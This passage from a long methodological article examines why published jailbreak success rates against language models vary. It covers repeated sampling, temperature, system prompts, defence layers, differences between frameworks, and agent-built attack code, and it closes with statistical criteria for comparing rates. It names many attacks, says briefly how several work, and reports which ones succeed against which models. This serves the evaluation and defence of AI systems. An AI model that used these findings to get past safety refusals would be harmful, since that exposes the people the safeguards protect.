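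Two other settings limit which tokens the chatbot can choose. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With a top-p of 0.9, "Sorry" is the only token in the group, so the chatbot never starts with "The", however often someone asks.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but does not remove it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that prompts flipped between refusal and compliance at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

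### One hundred answers to the same request

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve. They sent Llama 2 7B the 50 AdvBench requests from their main benchmark, unmodified, and collected 100 answers to each. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, the software that ran the model.

| Judge | One answer per request | At least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
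| Phrase matching | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier | 0% | 80% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading | — | About 42% |

The 100% means only that every request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. Some answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

The rubric's 50% also needs some caution, because with 100 answers per request, a false positive rate of 0.7% would produce that score by itself if the errors were independent. The informal reading makes it unlikely that most of the successes were false, since it largely matched the rubric on the requests the rubric had counted as successes, but it rests on one author's subjective standard.

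The 0% and the 50% can both be accurate. Suppose the model complies 5% of the time with each of 25 requests and never complies with the other 25. With one response per request, there is a 28% chance that it refuses all 50. With 100 responses per request, nearly all of the 25 vulnerable requests succeed at least once, so the success rate is about 50%.

A single refusal is very weak evidence that the target will keep refusing a request. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only a success probability above 95% per attempt. A hundred independent refusals in a row would rule out anything above about 3%.

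Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. They tested this on one small model from 2023, so newer models may well behave differently.

### Why the average can stay flat

A 2023 paper by Huang and others made repeated sampling known as an attack. Their method kept the request unchanged, varied the temperature, top-k and top-p, and drew 392 answers per request. They concluded that some of these settings make a model more vulnerable. The paper also introduced the MaliciousInstruct requests.

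The method's success could have come from the settings or from the number of tries. To separate the two, Chouldechova and colleagues ran the 100 MaliciousInstruct requests on Llama 2 7B and 13B under the same 49 settings, with 49 answers per request at each setting, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. They calculated a one-shot rate and a best-of-49 rate for each setting.

On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. Most of the method's gain therefore came from combining random sampling with many tries.

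To see how one rate can rise while the other stays flat, suppose someone asks the bookseller's chatbot about 100 detective novels.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of the novels | Reveals the ending every time | Reveals it 60% of the time |
| The other 80 | Never reveals the ending | Reveals it 10% of the time |
| One-shot rate | 20% | 20% |
| Best-of-49 rate | 20% | Over 99% |

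At the high temperature, the chatbot is less likely to give away the first 20 endings and more likely to give away the rest. These changes cancel out in the average. But an ending with a 10% chance of being given away on each try will almost certainly be given away at least once in 49 tries, so the best-of-49 rate rises sharply.

The real results followed this pattern. As the temperature increased, the success probability fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to a small value for others. So whether a high temperature makes the model more vulnerable depends on how many tries an attacker gets.

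The one-shot rate on the 7B model rose more clearly with temperature, so the flat average does not hold for every model. The best-of-49 rates may also be too high. They rely on the original paper's classifier, which counted replies made up only of special marker tokens as harmful until Huang and others filtered them out. High temperatures probably also produce more junk of other kinds.

### A baseline with the same number of responses

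An attack that gets many tries will beat a single try of the original request, even if the attack's prompts are no better. Sending the original request the same number of times, with the same sampling settings, controls for this.

In JailbreakRadar, Llama 2 7B answered 31% of the 160 questions when asked each one once with no attack. The strongest attack scored 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same questions without an attack, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got a success rate of 83%.

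Different judges scored the 83% and the 88%, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Some of the questions, such as one about adult dating apps, are also fairly innocent, so a model has little reason to refuse them. Even so, the strongest attack's lead over plain requests shrinks from 57 percentage points to about 5 once plain requests get a similar number of tries.

The eight-attack benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues uses one response to each plain request as its baseline, which is a fair comparison only for attacks that also get one response. On Llama 2 7B, DeepInception scored 30% under the rubric with one response per request, while plain requests scored 0%, so its wording clearly helped. PAIR scored 8% with up to nine responses per request, and sending each plain request nine times might have done just as well.

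The missing baseline is a bigger problem in their follow-up on Vicuna-7B, where rewriting and DeepInception swapped ranks. Rewriting did worse than no attack, succeeding on 16% of the requests with up to five responses each, while the plain requests succeeded 24% of the time with one response each.

If every request had the same 24% chance, five independent plain responses would succeed on

1 − (1 − 0.24)^5 = 75%

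Uneven difficulty would lower that figure, but it could still exceed the 66% that DeepInception scored with five responses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that DeepInception beats asking the plain question five times.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend keeping the results for each request, so that readers can see which requests would have succeeded anyway.

This baseline is of little use when the target runs at temperature 0, as in HarmBench and JailbreakBench, because repeating a plain request returns nearly the same reply. An attack can still gain from extra tries because each of its prompts is different. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a stronger baseline. It would also work at temperature 0, since it randomly changes the spelling of each prompt.

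### Safety prompts and chat templates

In *Bag of Tricks*, Xu and colleagues measured the effects of two other target settings. In one test they added a system prompt telling the model to avoid harmful content, and in another they replaced each model's own chat template with a generic one. In the table, "usual" means the model's own template and no safety prompt.

| Target | AutoDAN, usual | AutoDAN, safety prompt | AutoDAN, generic template | PAIR, usual | PAIR, safety prompt | PAIR, generic template |
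|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 0% | 46% | 16% | 0% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 0% | 68% | 8% | 0% | 26% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 64% | 80% | 68% | 32% | 80% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 88% | 60% | 82% | 42% | 26% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 82% | 74% | 88% | 60% | 80% |

The safety prompt lowered the success rate in all ten comparisons, by 8 to 36 points, but it affected the two attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, unequally. On Mistral-7B, AutoDAN led PAIR by 2 points in the usual setup and by 22 with the safety prompt, but trailed it by 6 with the generic template.

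Xu and colleagues conclude that a model's own template makes it more robust, but only half of the ten comparisons support this. In the other half, the generic template lowered the success rate. The study apparently ran the usual setup twice, once for each test, and the results differed by up to 4 points, so small gaps in the table may be noise. AutoDAN's jump from 14% to 68% on Llama 3 8B is far too large to be noise. Templates can also be the basis of an attack, as in *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), which tested twelve open models. It found that plain requests succeeded less than 3% of the time on eleven of them.

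Early papers differed on whether to use a safety prompt. According to Xu and colleagues, the GCG paper used one and the AutoDAN paper did not, so AutoDAN had the easier target.

Using each model's standard system prompt doesn't solve this problem. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) prints the prompts it used for Llama 2 and Vicuna. Llama 2's contains a long list of safety rules, while Vicuna's has only an instruction to give helpful, detailed and polite answers. Any difference in results between the two models could therefore come partly from the prompts.

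A defence that lowers the attack success rate can also make models answer fewer harmless requests. When Helm and colleagues put an example of a refused attack before each request as a defence, the share of harmless requests that the models answered fell from 73% to 41%, as measured by phrase matching.

### Ordinary system prompts

System prompts unrelated to safety can matter as much. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prepared attack prompts against seven open models in their default state, then sent the same prompts again after giving each model one of five personalities, such as agreeable or conscientious. The temperature was 0, and GPT-4 judged the responses to 50 AdvBench requests.

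These are the results for Llama 2 7B. "Random search" is the attack that led JailbreakBench.

| System prompt | PAIR | Random search | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Open | 2% | 14% | 16% |
| Conscientious | 2% | 58% | 16% |
| Extraverted | 8% | 16% | 18% |
| Agreeable | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Neurotic | 0% | 44% | 18% |

The random-search attack ranked last with the default prompt and first with the conscientious one. Without an attack, the requests scored 0% under every prompt, so the personalities alone did not make the model answer harmful requests.

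The effect can also go the other way. AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% with the agreeable prompt.

Park and colleagues stress that in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default. This is weak evidence that the prompts have an effect, because if the default and the five personalities differed only by chance, one of the personalities would still score highest about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The large shifts in success rate are much better evidence.

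The rise from 2% to 58% also depends on the requests. On MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, the random-search attack scored 0% against Llama 2 7B under all six prompts. Its scores against other models did change on those sets. For example, its score against Llama 3 8B fell from 58% to 30% on JailbreakBench with two of the personalities.

Park and colleagues then tried 15 job descriptions that people had shared online for use with chatbots. With the same attack and the AdvBench requests, the success rate on Llama 2 7B ranged from 10% for an executive assistant to 86% for a creative writing coach. All 15 job descriptions and all five personalities gave a higher rate than the default 2%. Some of the effect may therefore come from adding any system prompt, whatever its content. Repeating the attack with a neutral prompt of similar length could test this.

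Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the result. On Llama 2 13B, the agreeable prompt lowered the random-search attack's success rate from 14% to 6%, but the rate averaged 18.4% across ten paraphrases of that prompt.

To summarise how much a model's results vary, Park and colleagues propose a State Sensitivity Indicator:

indicator = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rates)

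The success rates are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a result of 1 means that the system prompt made no difference. Under the random-search attack, Llama 2 7B scores 0.600 and Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.621. These scores are nearly equal, even though every personality made Llama 2 7B easier to attack than its default did and made Llama 3.1 8B harder to attack. A developer would need the separate success rates to know which effect the personalities had on their model.

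Helm and colleagues found a similarly wide range on Google's Gemma 3 4B, a somewhat newer model. Across 100 system prompts written by another language model, the attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Their attack set contains more than 2,600 prompts, so chance can explain very little of this variation. Published measurements of this kind come mostly from small open models, and the effect on the largest commercial models could be smaller or larger.

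### Protective layers around the model

A provider can also affect the result without changing the model, by adding a layer that screens or alters its inputs and outputs. Xu and colleagues tested several such layers on models they ran themselves. One of them, SmoothLLM, sends the target several slightly altered copies of a prompt and chooses the response by majority vote.

| Attack on Vicuna-13B | AdvBench, no layer | AdvBench, SmoothLLM | MaliciousInstruct, no layer | MaliciousInstruct, SmoothLLM |
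|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFUZZER | 92% | 4% | 93% | 84% |
| AutoDAN | 92% | 20% | 88% | 19% |
| PAIR | 36% | 12% | 41% | 41% |

On AdvBench, GPTFUZZER ties for first place without SmoothLLM but falls to 4% with it, below PAIR. On MaliciousInstruct, GPTFUZZER loses only 9 points with SmoothLLM and still leads at 84%. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is large enough to suggest a fault in one of the runs, since the attack, model and defense are the same.

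A defense layer can also make an attack more successful. RPO, which adds defensive text to the prompt, raised AutoDAN's success rate against Llama 2 7B from 32% to 54% on AdvBench and from 19% to 59% on MaliciousInstruct.

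## Why the same attack scores differently in different frameworks

Two research groups can test the same attack on the same model and publish success rates more than 40 points apart. The table compares GPT-4 results from Zhou and colleagues' EasyJailbreak benchmark with those from Fang and colleagues' Jailbreak Foundry, which uses AI agents to write the attack code. The last column gives the rate from the paper that introduced each attack.

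| Attack on GPT-4 | EasyJailbreak | Jailbreak Foundry | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 20% | 64.0% | 62% |
| DeepInception | 35% | 42.0% | 41.6% |
| ReNeLLM | 38% | 72.4% | 58.9% |

The rates disagree even more on Llama 2 7B, although its weights are public. The next table includes results from Nguyen and colleagues, who scored each attack with three judges. The PAIR column comes from the first version of the PAIR paper by Chao and colleagues, which tested only PAIR and GCG.

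| Attack on Llama 2 7B | EasyJailbreak | PAIR paper, 2023 | Nguyen, phrase matching | Nguyen, classifier | Nguyen, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 27% | 10% | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| GCG | 46% | 54% | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | — | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception | 8% | — | 48% | 0% | 30% |

### The gaps on GPT-4

EasyJailbreak reports 20% for PAIR, while the PAIR paper, Jailbreak Foundry and the TAP paper (which also tested PAIR) all report between 60% and 64%.

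Model updates are unlikely to explain the difference. The EasyJailbreak paper lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4, while the PAIR and Jailbreak Foundry papers list only "GPT-4". But if OpenAI had made GPT-4 much harder to attack, Jailbreak Foundry should have got a low success rate too, because its tests came about two years after EasyJailbreak's.

A smaller search budget could explain part of the gap. The PAIR paper allowed 60 prompts per request, and EasyJailbreak's code allows 25 by default. If attempts were independent and all requests equally hard, an attack that breaks 62% of requests with 60 prompts would, with 25, break

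1 − (1 − 0.62)^(25/60) = 33%

The figure would be higher if some requests were easier than others. So even if the benchmark used the default of 25, something else must have lowered the rate to 20%.

On other targets, EasyJailbreak reports a lower success rate than the PAIR paper for GPT-3.5 (19% against 60%) and GPT-4, but a higher one for Llama 2 7B (27% against 10%). A smaller budget, a weaker attacker model or a stricter judge would normally lower all three rates, so the two evaluations probably differed in more than one way.

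For Llama 2, the system prompt may well explain the difference in scores. Chao and colleagues used the model's default prompt, which contains a long list of safety rules. Xu and colleagues found that a safety prompt cut PAIR's success rate on this model from 16% to 0%. EasyJailbreak's description of its setup doesn't mention system prompts, and leaving out the default one would make Llama 2 easier to attack.

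For the OpenAI models, the attacker model and the judge are both plausible causes. In the PAIR paper, the same GPT-4 judge stopped each search and counted the successes, so any reply it wrongly passed counted as a success. EasyJailbreak rescored the replies with GPT-4-turbo and different instructions. Rescoring EasyJailbreak's published outputs with PAIR's instructions would show how much the judge contributed. The attacker model's contribution would still be unknown, because the EasyJailbreak paper doesn't name its attacker model.

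ReNeLLM also needs an attacker model, so part of its gap may have the same cause. But Jailbreak Foundry's version also differs from the original code, because it fixes the sampling temperature at 0.5 instead of drawing a new value for each call. Jailbreak Foundry's 72.4% is well above the 58.9% in ReNeLLM's own paper, so EasyJailbreak's version may not be the only cause of the gap.

The three rates for DeepInception, which uses a fixed template and no attacker model, are much closer together. Jailbreak Foundry's 42% is apparently 21 of 50 requests. With so few requests, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 29% to 56%, so chance could explain the difference from EasyJailbreak's 35%.

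### Two versions of PAIR's own results

PAIR's own figures changed between versions of its paper.

| | First version, 2023 | July 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50 from AdvBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| Attacker model | Vicuna-13B | Mixtral 8x7B |
| Prompts per request | Up to 60 | Up to 90 |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Llama Guard |
| Success on GPT-4 | 62% | 48% |
| Success on Llama 2 7B | 10% | 4% |
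| Success on Vicuna-13B | 100% | 88% |

The later version had a larger budget and a better attacker model, so neither can explain the lower rates. Llama Guard is a likely reason, since it missed 61% of the successes in JailbreakBench's test of judges. The new requests may also be harder. Because the requests and the judge changed together, we can't tell from these results how much each contributed.

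JailbreakBench reports a 69% success rate for PAIR on Vicuna, while the later version of the PAIR paper reports 88%, apparently with the same requests and attacker model. JailbreakBench doesn't use its final judge during the search. PAIR's own algorithm uses one judge for both the search and the final score, so a false positive on any of up to 90 attempts per request counts as a success. This could account for much of the 19-point gap, but the final judges themselves also differ.

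HarmBench reports a 61% success rate for PAIR on a Mistral 7B model, while EasyJailbreak reports 95%. The two frameworks use different requests, and HarmBench's include copyright requests, which seldom succeed. They also use different judges, and possibly different attacker models and versions of Mistral 7B.

The 2024 version of the PAIR paper keeps the old AdvBench results in an appendix, with two unexplained changes. The 72% success rate that the first version reported for PaLM-2 now appears under Gemini, with the same average number of queries, so this looks like the old result with a new label. The paper also now lists 5,120 queries for GCG instead of 256,000, although GCG's success rates are the same.

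Fang and colleagues compare their 64% with the old 62%, which makes sense because both figures come from AdvBench and a GPT-4 judge. Their result is 16 points higher than the 48% in the newer main results.

### The gaps on Llama 2

For PAIR, most of the disagreement on Llama 2 comes from the judge. Nguyen and colleagues report success rates from 8% to 88%, depending on the judge. The 8% comes from their rubric and represents four successes in 50 requests. The two versions of the PAIR paper report five in 50 and four in 100. With so few successes, these three rates can't be reliably told apart, even though the experiments allowed 9, 60 and 90 prompts per request. EasyJailbreak reports a clearly higher rate of 27%, and its project page lists 52%.

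Nguyen and colleagues also ran GCG for only 250 optimisation steps, while the PAIR paper ran it for 500. The shorter search may explain some of the drop from 54% to 18%, but the judges and sampling settings differed too.

AutoDAN's results are harder to explain. It scored 51% in EasyJailbreak but at most 4% in the later study, while Xu and colleagues got 28% and Park and colleagues got 16%.

The target most likely refused far more often in the later study, and the judge probably isn't the main cause of the difference in scores. Phrase matching might count a harmful answer with a warning as a failed attack, while EasyJailbreak's judge would count it as a success. But the rubric ignores most disclaimers, and AutoDAN still scored 0% under it.

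The system prompt could account for the whole gap, because a safety prompt lowered AutoDAN's success rate on this model from 28% to 0% in Xu and colleagues' test. Nguyen and colleagues list seven sampling settings for Llama 2 but no system prompt.

The way they ran the model could also explain the difference. AutoDAN picks its prompts by calculating how likely the model is to begin its reply with particular words, and GCG also needs gradients. Ollama, the software that ran the model for the final responses, doesn't provide gradients, so the searches presumably used a separate copy of Llama 2. Prompts tuned on that copy could work less well in Ollama if the chat template or numerical precision was different.

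In the later study, changing only the judge moved DeepInception's success rate from 0% to 48%, so EasyJailbreak's 8% could come from very similar replies.

### How Jailbreak Foundry rebuilds an attack

Many of these score gaps are hard to diagnose because a published attack leaves many choices to whoever codes it. Jailbreak Foundry (released in February 2026, with a major revision to its paper in July) uses AI agents to code the attacks, then checks each result against the original paper.

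1. A planning agent reads the attack's paper, including the appendices, and writes a detailed plan with the prompts, settings and stopping rules. If the original code is public, it takes missing details from there.
2. A coding agent writes the attack from the plan and tests it until it runs without errors on at least one request.
3. An auditing agent compares the code with the plan line by line, without running it, and returns a list of faults for the coding agent to fix. This repeats until the auditor finds no faults or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
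4. The system runs the finished attack under the original paper's conditions, as far as possible, and compares the success rates.

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, counting variants separately. The original code was available for 22 of them. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the plans, Claude 4.5 Sonnet turned them into code and GPT-5.1 Codex did the audits. The process took 28 minutes per attack on average.

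The plan is the weak point because the coding and auditing agents don't read the original paper, and the auditor is instructed to accept code that matches the plan even if it differs from the paper. If the planning agent misreads the paper, the other two may reproduce the mistake.

In one experiment, the success rate of GTA, a multi-turn attack built on game-theory scenarios, fell from 100% to 46% when Kimi K2.5 replaced Gemini as the planner. Without a planner, it was 94%. The weaker planner made little difference to PUZZLED, a simpler attack. These were single runs, but a 54-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

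A similar mistake could go unnoticed in a hand-coded toolkit if its team doesn't check the recipes against the published rates.

### How closely the rates match

Fang and colleagues report that the rebuilt attacks' success rates are on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones. Individual gaps range from −16 to +20 points, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so the average is a poor guide to any single attack.

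The average absolute gap from the published success rates is 5.7 percentage points using the gaps listed in the paper. Recalculating the gaps from the success rates gives 5.9, because three of the listed gaps don't match the rates beside them. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within 5 points of their published rates, and six differed by more than 10.

The procedure also pushes the average upward. When an attack falls more than 10 points short of its published rate, another agent looks for the reason and repairs the code. The system keeps the repaired version if its rate is at least as high as before. It makes no repair when an attack scores 20 points above its published rate.

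Six attacks went through this repair, which shrank their average gap from −16.2 to −7.6 points. That raised the average across all 30 attacks by a little under 2 points, so without the repairs the average gap would have been about −1.5, which is still small. Repairing an attack that clearly underperforms is sensible, but the system used the published rates to decide which attacks needed more work, so the +0.26 average gap isn't an independent test of the system.

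The average also hides a difference between attacks rebuilt with access to the original code, which averaged 2.0 points above their published rates, and the eight rebuilt from the paper alone, which averaged 4.5 points below. The groups contain different attacks, so the difference may not be due to code access alone, but it suggests that attacks without public code tend to be weaker when rebuilt.

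Chance explains some of the gaps. Most of the rebuilt attacks have AdvBench success rates that are multiples of 2%, which suggests they were tested on about 50 requests. If an attack's true success rate is 80%, the rate measured on a random sample of 50 requests has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. A perfect copy of an attack could therefore easily differ from the published rate by 5 points, and a slightly wrong copy could match it.

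The conditions also sometimes differed from those in the original papers. For example, three of the papers had used human judges, whom Fang and colleagues replaced with GPT-4o.

### When equal rates hide different code

An attack can match its published rate without working the same way as the published version. Half of the 30 published rates are at least 90%, which leaves little room for differences to show. GTA matched its published rate of 100%, but a version with a longer search or a better attacker model might also score 100%.

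ReNeLLM is a clearer example. Its published success rate is 58.9%, but the full system's version scored 72.4%. When Fang and colleagues removed the planning agent, the resulting version scored 58.0%. By success rate alone, the version made without planning would be the more faithful copy, but its lower rate could come from mistakes that happened to cancel out the overshoot.

The July revision adds some direct checks for this reason. One check compares the original and rebuilt versions of an attack that rewords requests in the past tense, using the same three requests. Both versions succeeded on the same two requests and failed on the third after 20 attempts. They needed the same number of attempts for one of the successes, but for the other, one version needed one attempt and the other version needed three.

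The revision also compares four attacks with their original code on eight criteria, for a maximum of 16 points.

| Attack | Score out of 16 | Gap from published rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 16 | +0.4 |
| TrojFill | 15 | −9.5 |
| ReNeLLM | 13 | +13.5 |
| ABJ | 12 | +4.9 |

(The paper lists TrojFill's gap as −6.3, but its success rates are 87.5% and 97.0%.)

All four attacks passed, and most of the deductions were for changed defaults or for extra code that never runs under normal settings. These results are better evidence of fidelity than the success rates are, but they cover only four attacks. Faithful code can still produce a different success rate. TrojFill lost only one point, but its success rate was well below the published one.

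Fang and colleagues suspect that TrojFill's gap comes from the surrounding software, and they give a similar explanation for ISA, an attack that rewords a request to disguise its intent. ISA scored 56% instead of the published 72%, and the repair didn't help. The core of the attack already matched the original code. The likely remaining causes were message formatting, the default limit on response length and the way the software passed prompts between the attack's two steps. These settings belong to the framework, so a correctly coded attack could still score differently in each one.

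Frameworks also treat errors differently. Jailbreak Foundry excludes a request from the success rate if a call to a model keeps failing. OpenRT counts an attack that crashes as a failure. Suppose an attack succeeds on 23 of 50 requests and crashes on five. Jailbreak Foundry would report 23 out of 45, or 51.1%, and OpenRT would report 46%. If crashes are more common on hard requests, leaving them out makes the attack look stronger than it is.

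### What the original code adds

The best evidence on undocumented settings comes from the five attacks that the agents rebuilt both with and without the original code. Access to the code raised the average success rate by about 20 percentage points, but the gain varied greatly between attacks. Each paper-only rate below is the rate with code minus the reported gain.

| Attack | Published rate | From the paper alone | With the original code |
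|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100% | 51.4% | 100% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |

GTA is the clearest example of how undocumented defaults affect an attack's score. Working from the paper alone, the agents produced an attack about half as successful as the published one, and using the code closed the gap completely. The details that papers on such attacks leave out include longer background descriptions for the roles and strict output format rules. A toolkit team working only from the GTA paper could easily conclude that the attack is mediocre.

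For the other four attacks, the version built with the code was stronger, but its success rate was further from the published rate than that of the version built from the paper alone. For SATA-MLM, which hides key words and asks the model to fill them in, Fang and colleagues attribute the result above the published rate partly to stronger retries. Stronger retries change the attack, so the higher rate isn't a better reproduction of the original result.

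The average gain is also not typical of jailbreak papers, because the researchers chose some of the five attacks for having the largest overshoots among the 30. GTA and SATA-MLM account for most of the gain, and two of the five gained only about 5 points. The experiment does show that details missing from a paper can change a success rate by almost 50 points, more than any of the gaps on GPT-4 in the opening table.

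### Thirty attacks on ten targets

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. They ran each attack with the settings from its own paper, so the budgets differ. The table shows the five models with the most detailed published results.

| Target | Average over 30 attacks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
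| GPT-4o | 74.5% | — | — |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | — | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

GPT-5.1's average attack success rate of 29.5% is a poor guide to what an attacker would experience. Six attacks, including TAP and DeepInception, never succeeded. JAIL-CON, which interleaves a harmful task with a harmless one, succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests in its two variants. An attacker would choose JAIL-CON, so TAP's failure would do little to reassure the developer.

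Averages also exaggerate the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The average attack success rate is more than three times as high on GPT-5.1, but the best attack succeeds on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1 and 82% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B. Half of the attacks on GPT-OSS-120B scored 0%, and two attacks account for almost half of its summed success rates. A benchmark that happened to omit those two would report an average of 5.0% and make the model look almost immune.

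JAIL-CON's two variants also distort a comparison between types of attack. On GPT-5.1, the five attacks that sample many independent prompts averaged 50.9%, and those that revise prompts using the target's replies averaged 26.8%. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that sampling works better on this model, but without the two JAIL-CON variants, the sampling average falls to 23.5%, slightly below the average for attacks that use feedback.

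Frameworks can report very different results for the same attack, even on recent models. Jailbreak Foundry reports a 0% success rate for TAP on GPT-5.1, while He and colleagues report 50% on GPT-5. Both used GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-5.1 may be much more resistant to this kind of attack, but the attacker model could also explain the gap. TAP originally used Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023. If Jailbreak Foundry kept that setting against a target released in late 2025, the 0% may be due more to the weak attacker than to GPT-5.1's defenses.

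## When two success rates can be compared

Success rates such as TAP's 0% on GPT-5.1 and 50% on GPT-5 can't by themselves show which model is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the conditions such a comparison must meet to support a conclusion.

### From a clinical trial to a jailbreak

Their analogy is a medical trial in which some patients get a new treatment and others the standard one. After three years, 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are still alive. These rates describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better is about patients in general, so it compares two survival rates that nobody has observed. Statisticians call such an underlying quantity an estimand, and the observed rate is an estimate of it.

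Suppose the researchers had followed patients on the new treatment for two years and patients on the standard one for three. The new treatment would probably look better even if it did nothing, because fewer people die in two years than in three. Enrolling more patients would make the estimate of this misleading gap more precise, but it wouldn't remove the gap.

For jailbreaks, the argument runs as follows:

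1. Someone who calls one attack better, or one model safer, is making a claim that goes beyond the responses in the test.
2. The claim therefore compares two estimands, and the observed success rates are only evidence about them.
3. An estimand has four parts: what counts as a success, which requests the claim covers, the conditions of the attack (such as its budget and its access to the target), and the rule for combining several attempts into one result.
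4. If the two estimands aren't comparable, even perfect measurements of both can't support the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement conceptual coherence.
5. The observed rates also have to measure the estimands accurately, which they call measurement validity.

For a best-of-K rate, the estimand is

α = probability that s(q, yₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K

Here q is a request drawn at random from those the claim covers, yₜ is the target's response on attempt t under the stated conditions, and s is the true success criterion. A measured success rate uses n test requests in place of all those covered, and a judge in place of s.

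The estimand also has to match what people mean by "better" or "safer". Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a criterion that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Even if a judge applied this criterion perfectly, the result would not measure safety.

### A comparison that fails

The Huang paper's success rates for its own method and for GCG estimate different quantities, because its own method got 392 responses per request and GCG got one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring GCG on 392 responses too, using the suffixes it produces during its 500 steps. This would support a claim about success within a given number of responses, but not about success for a given amount of computation, because GCG would still use far more.

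Papers can also use the same label for different success rates. Suppose three templates each break a different 30 of 100 requests. The best single template scores 30%, but the three together break 90%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the GPTFUZZER paper uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the best single template, while JailbreakRadar uses it for a rate that allows a different attack for each request.

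### Matching estimands, poor measurements

Test requests can misrepresent the requests that a claim is about. In JailbreakRadar, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten questions in that category with the policy and judged that answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Several questions only asked whether the model could do something, such as help build a lobbying system, and a model that answers "yes" has not done any lobbying.

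For the same reason, they warn against comparing success rates across kinds of harm. A set of questions about adult content may be easier than a set about hate speech, and nobody has calibrated the two sets for difficulty.

The judge can also create a gap between equally safe models, even when it is equally accurate on both. In one of their examples, attacks succeed on 50% of requests to each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, it catches 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so it reports a 46% success rate. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so it reports 60%.

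Chouldechova and colleagues also cite results for the random-search attack that ranked first on JailbreakBench, where changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's rates of acceptable responses with and without an attack. It uses the same evaluators for both rates to make them comparable. This helps, but the evaluators' error rates may still differ with and without the attack.

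### A comparison that passes

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested commercial models for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. They combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 variants, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by an experienced tester. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyberattacks. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

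Of the 1,000 random variants, 63 were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, and none were against Claude Fable 5. One possible reading is that Grok 4.5 was easier to break with such variants than Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

The variants, requests and threshold were the same for both models, but two settings differed. In the first round of tests, Claude ran at a medium reasoning level and Grok at a high one. Claude's replies could also be up to 128,000 tokens long, compared with 30,000 for Grok. If anything, both differences would have raised the attack success rate on Claude relative to Grok, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak and a higher length limit leaves more room for harmful content.

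GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content it contained, and a reply counted as a success only if it passed on all three. On 600 human-labelled replies, this judge wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. Those misses could matter if most came from Claude, but neither the judge nor the labellers found any successes in a random sample of 100 replies from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7.

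The claim holds up, but it is narrow. None of the variants adapted to the target's replies, and Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The results are also for whole commercial services, including any filters.

### How much of a gap can come from chance

In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, rewriting succeeded on 32 of 50 requests to Vicuna-7B, or 64%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues also use:

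( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

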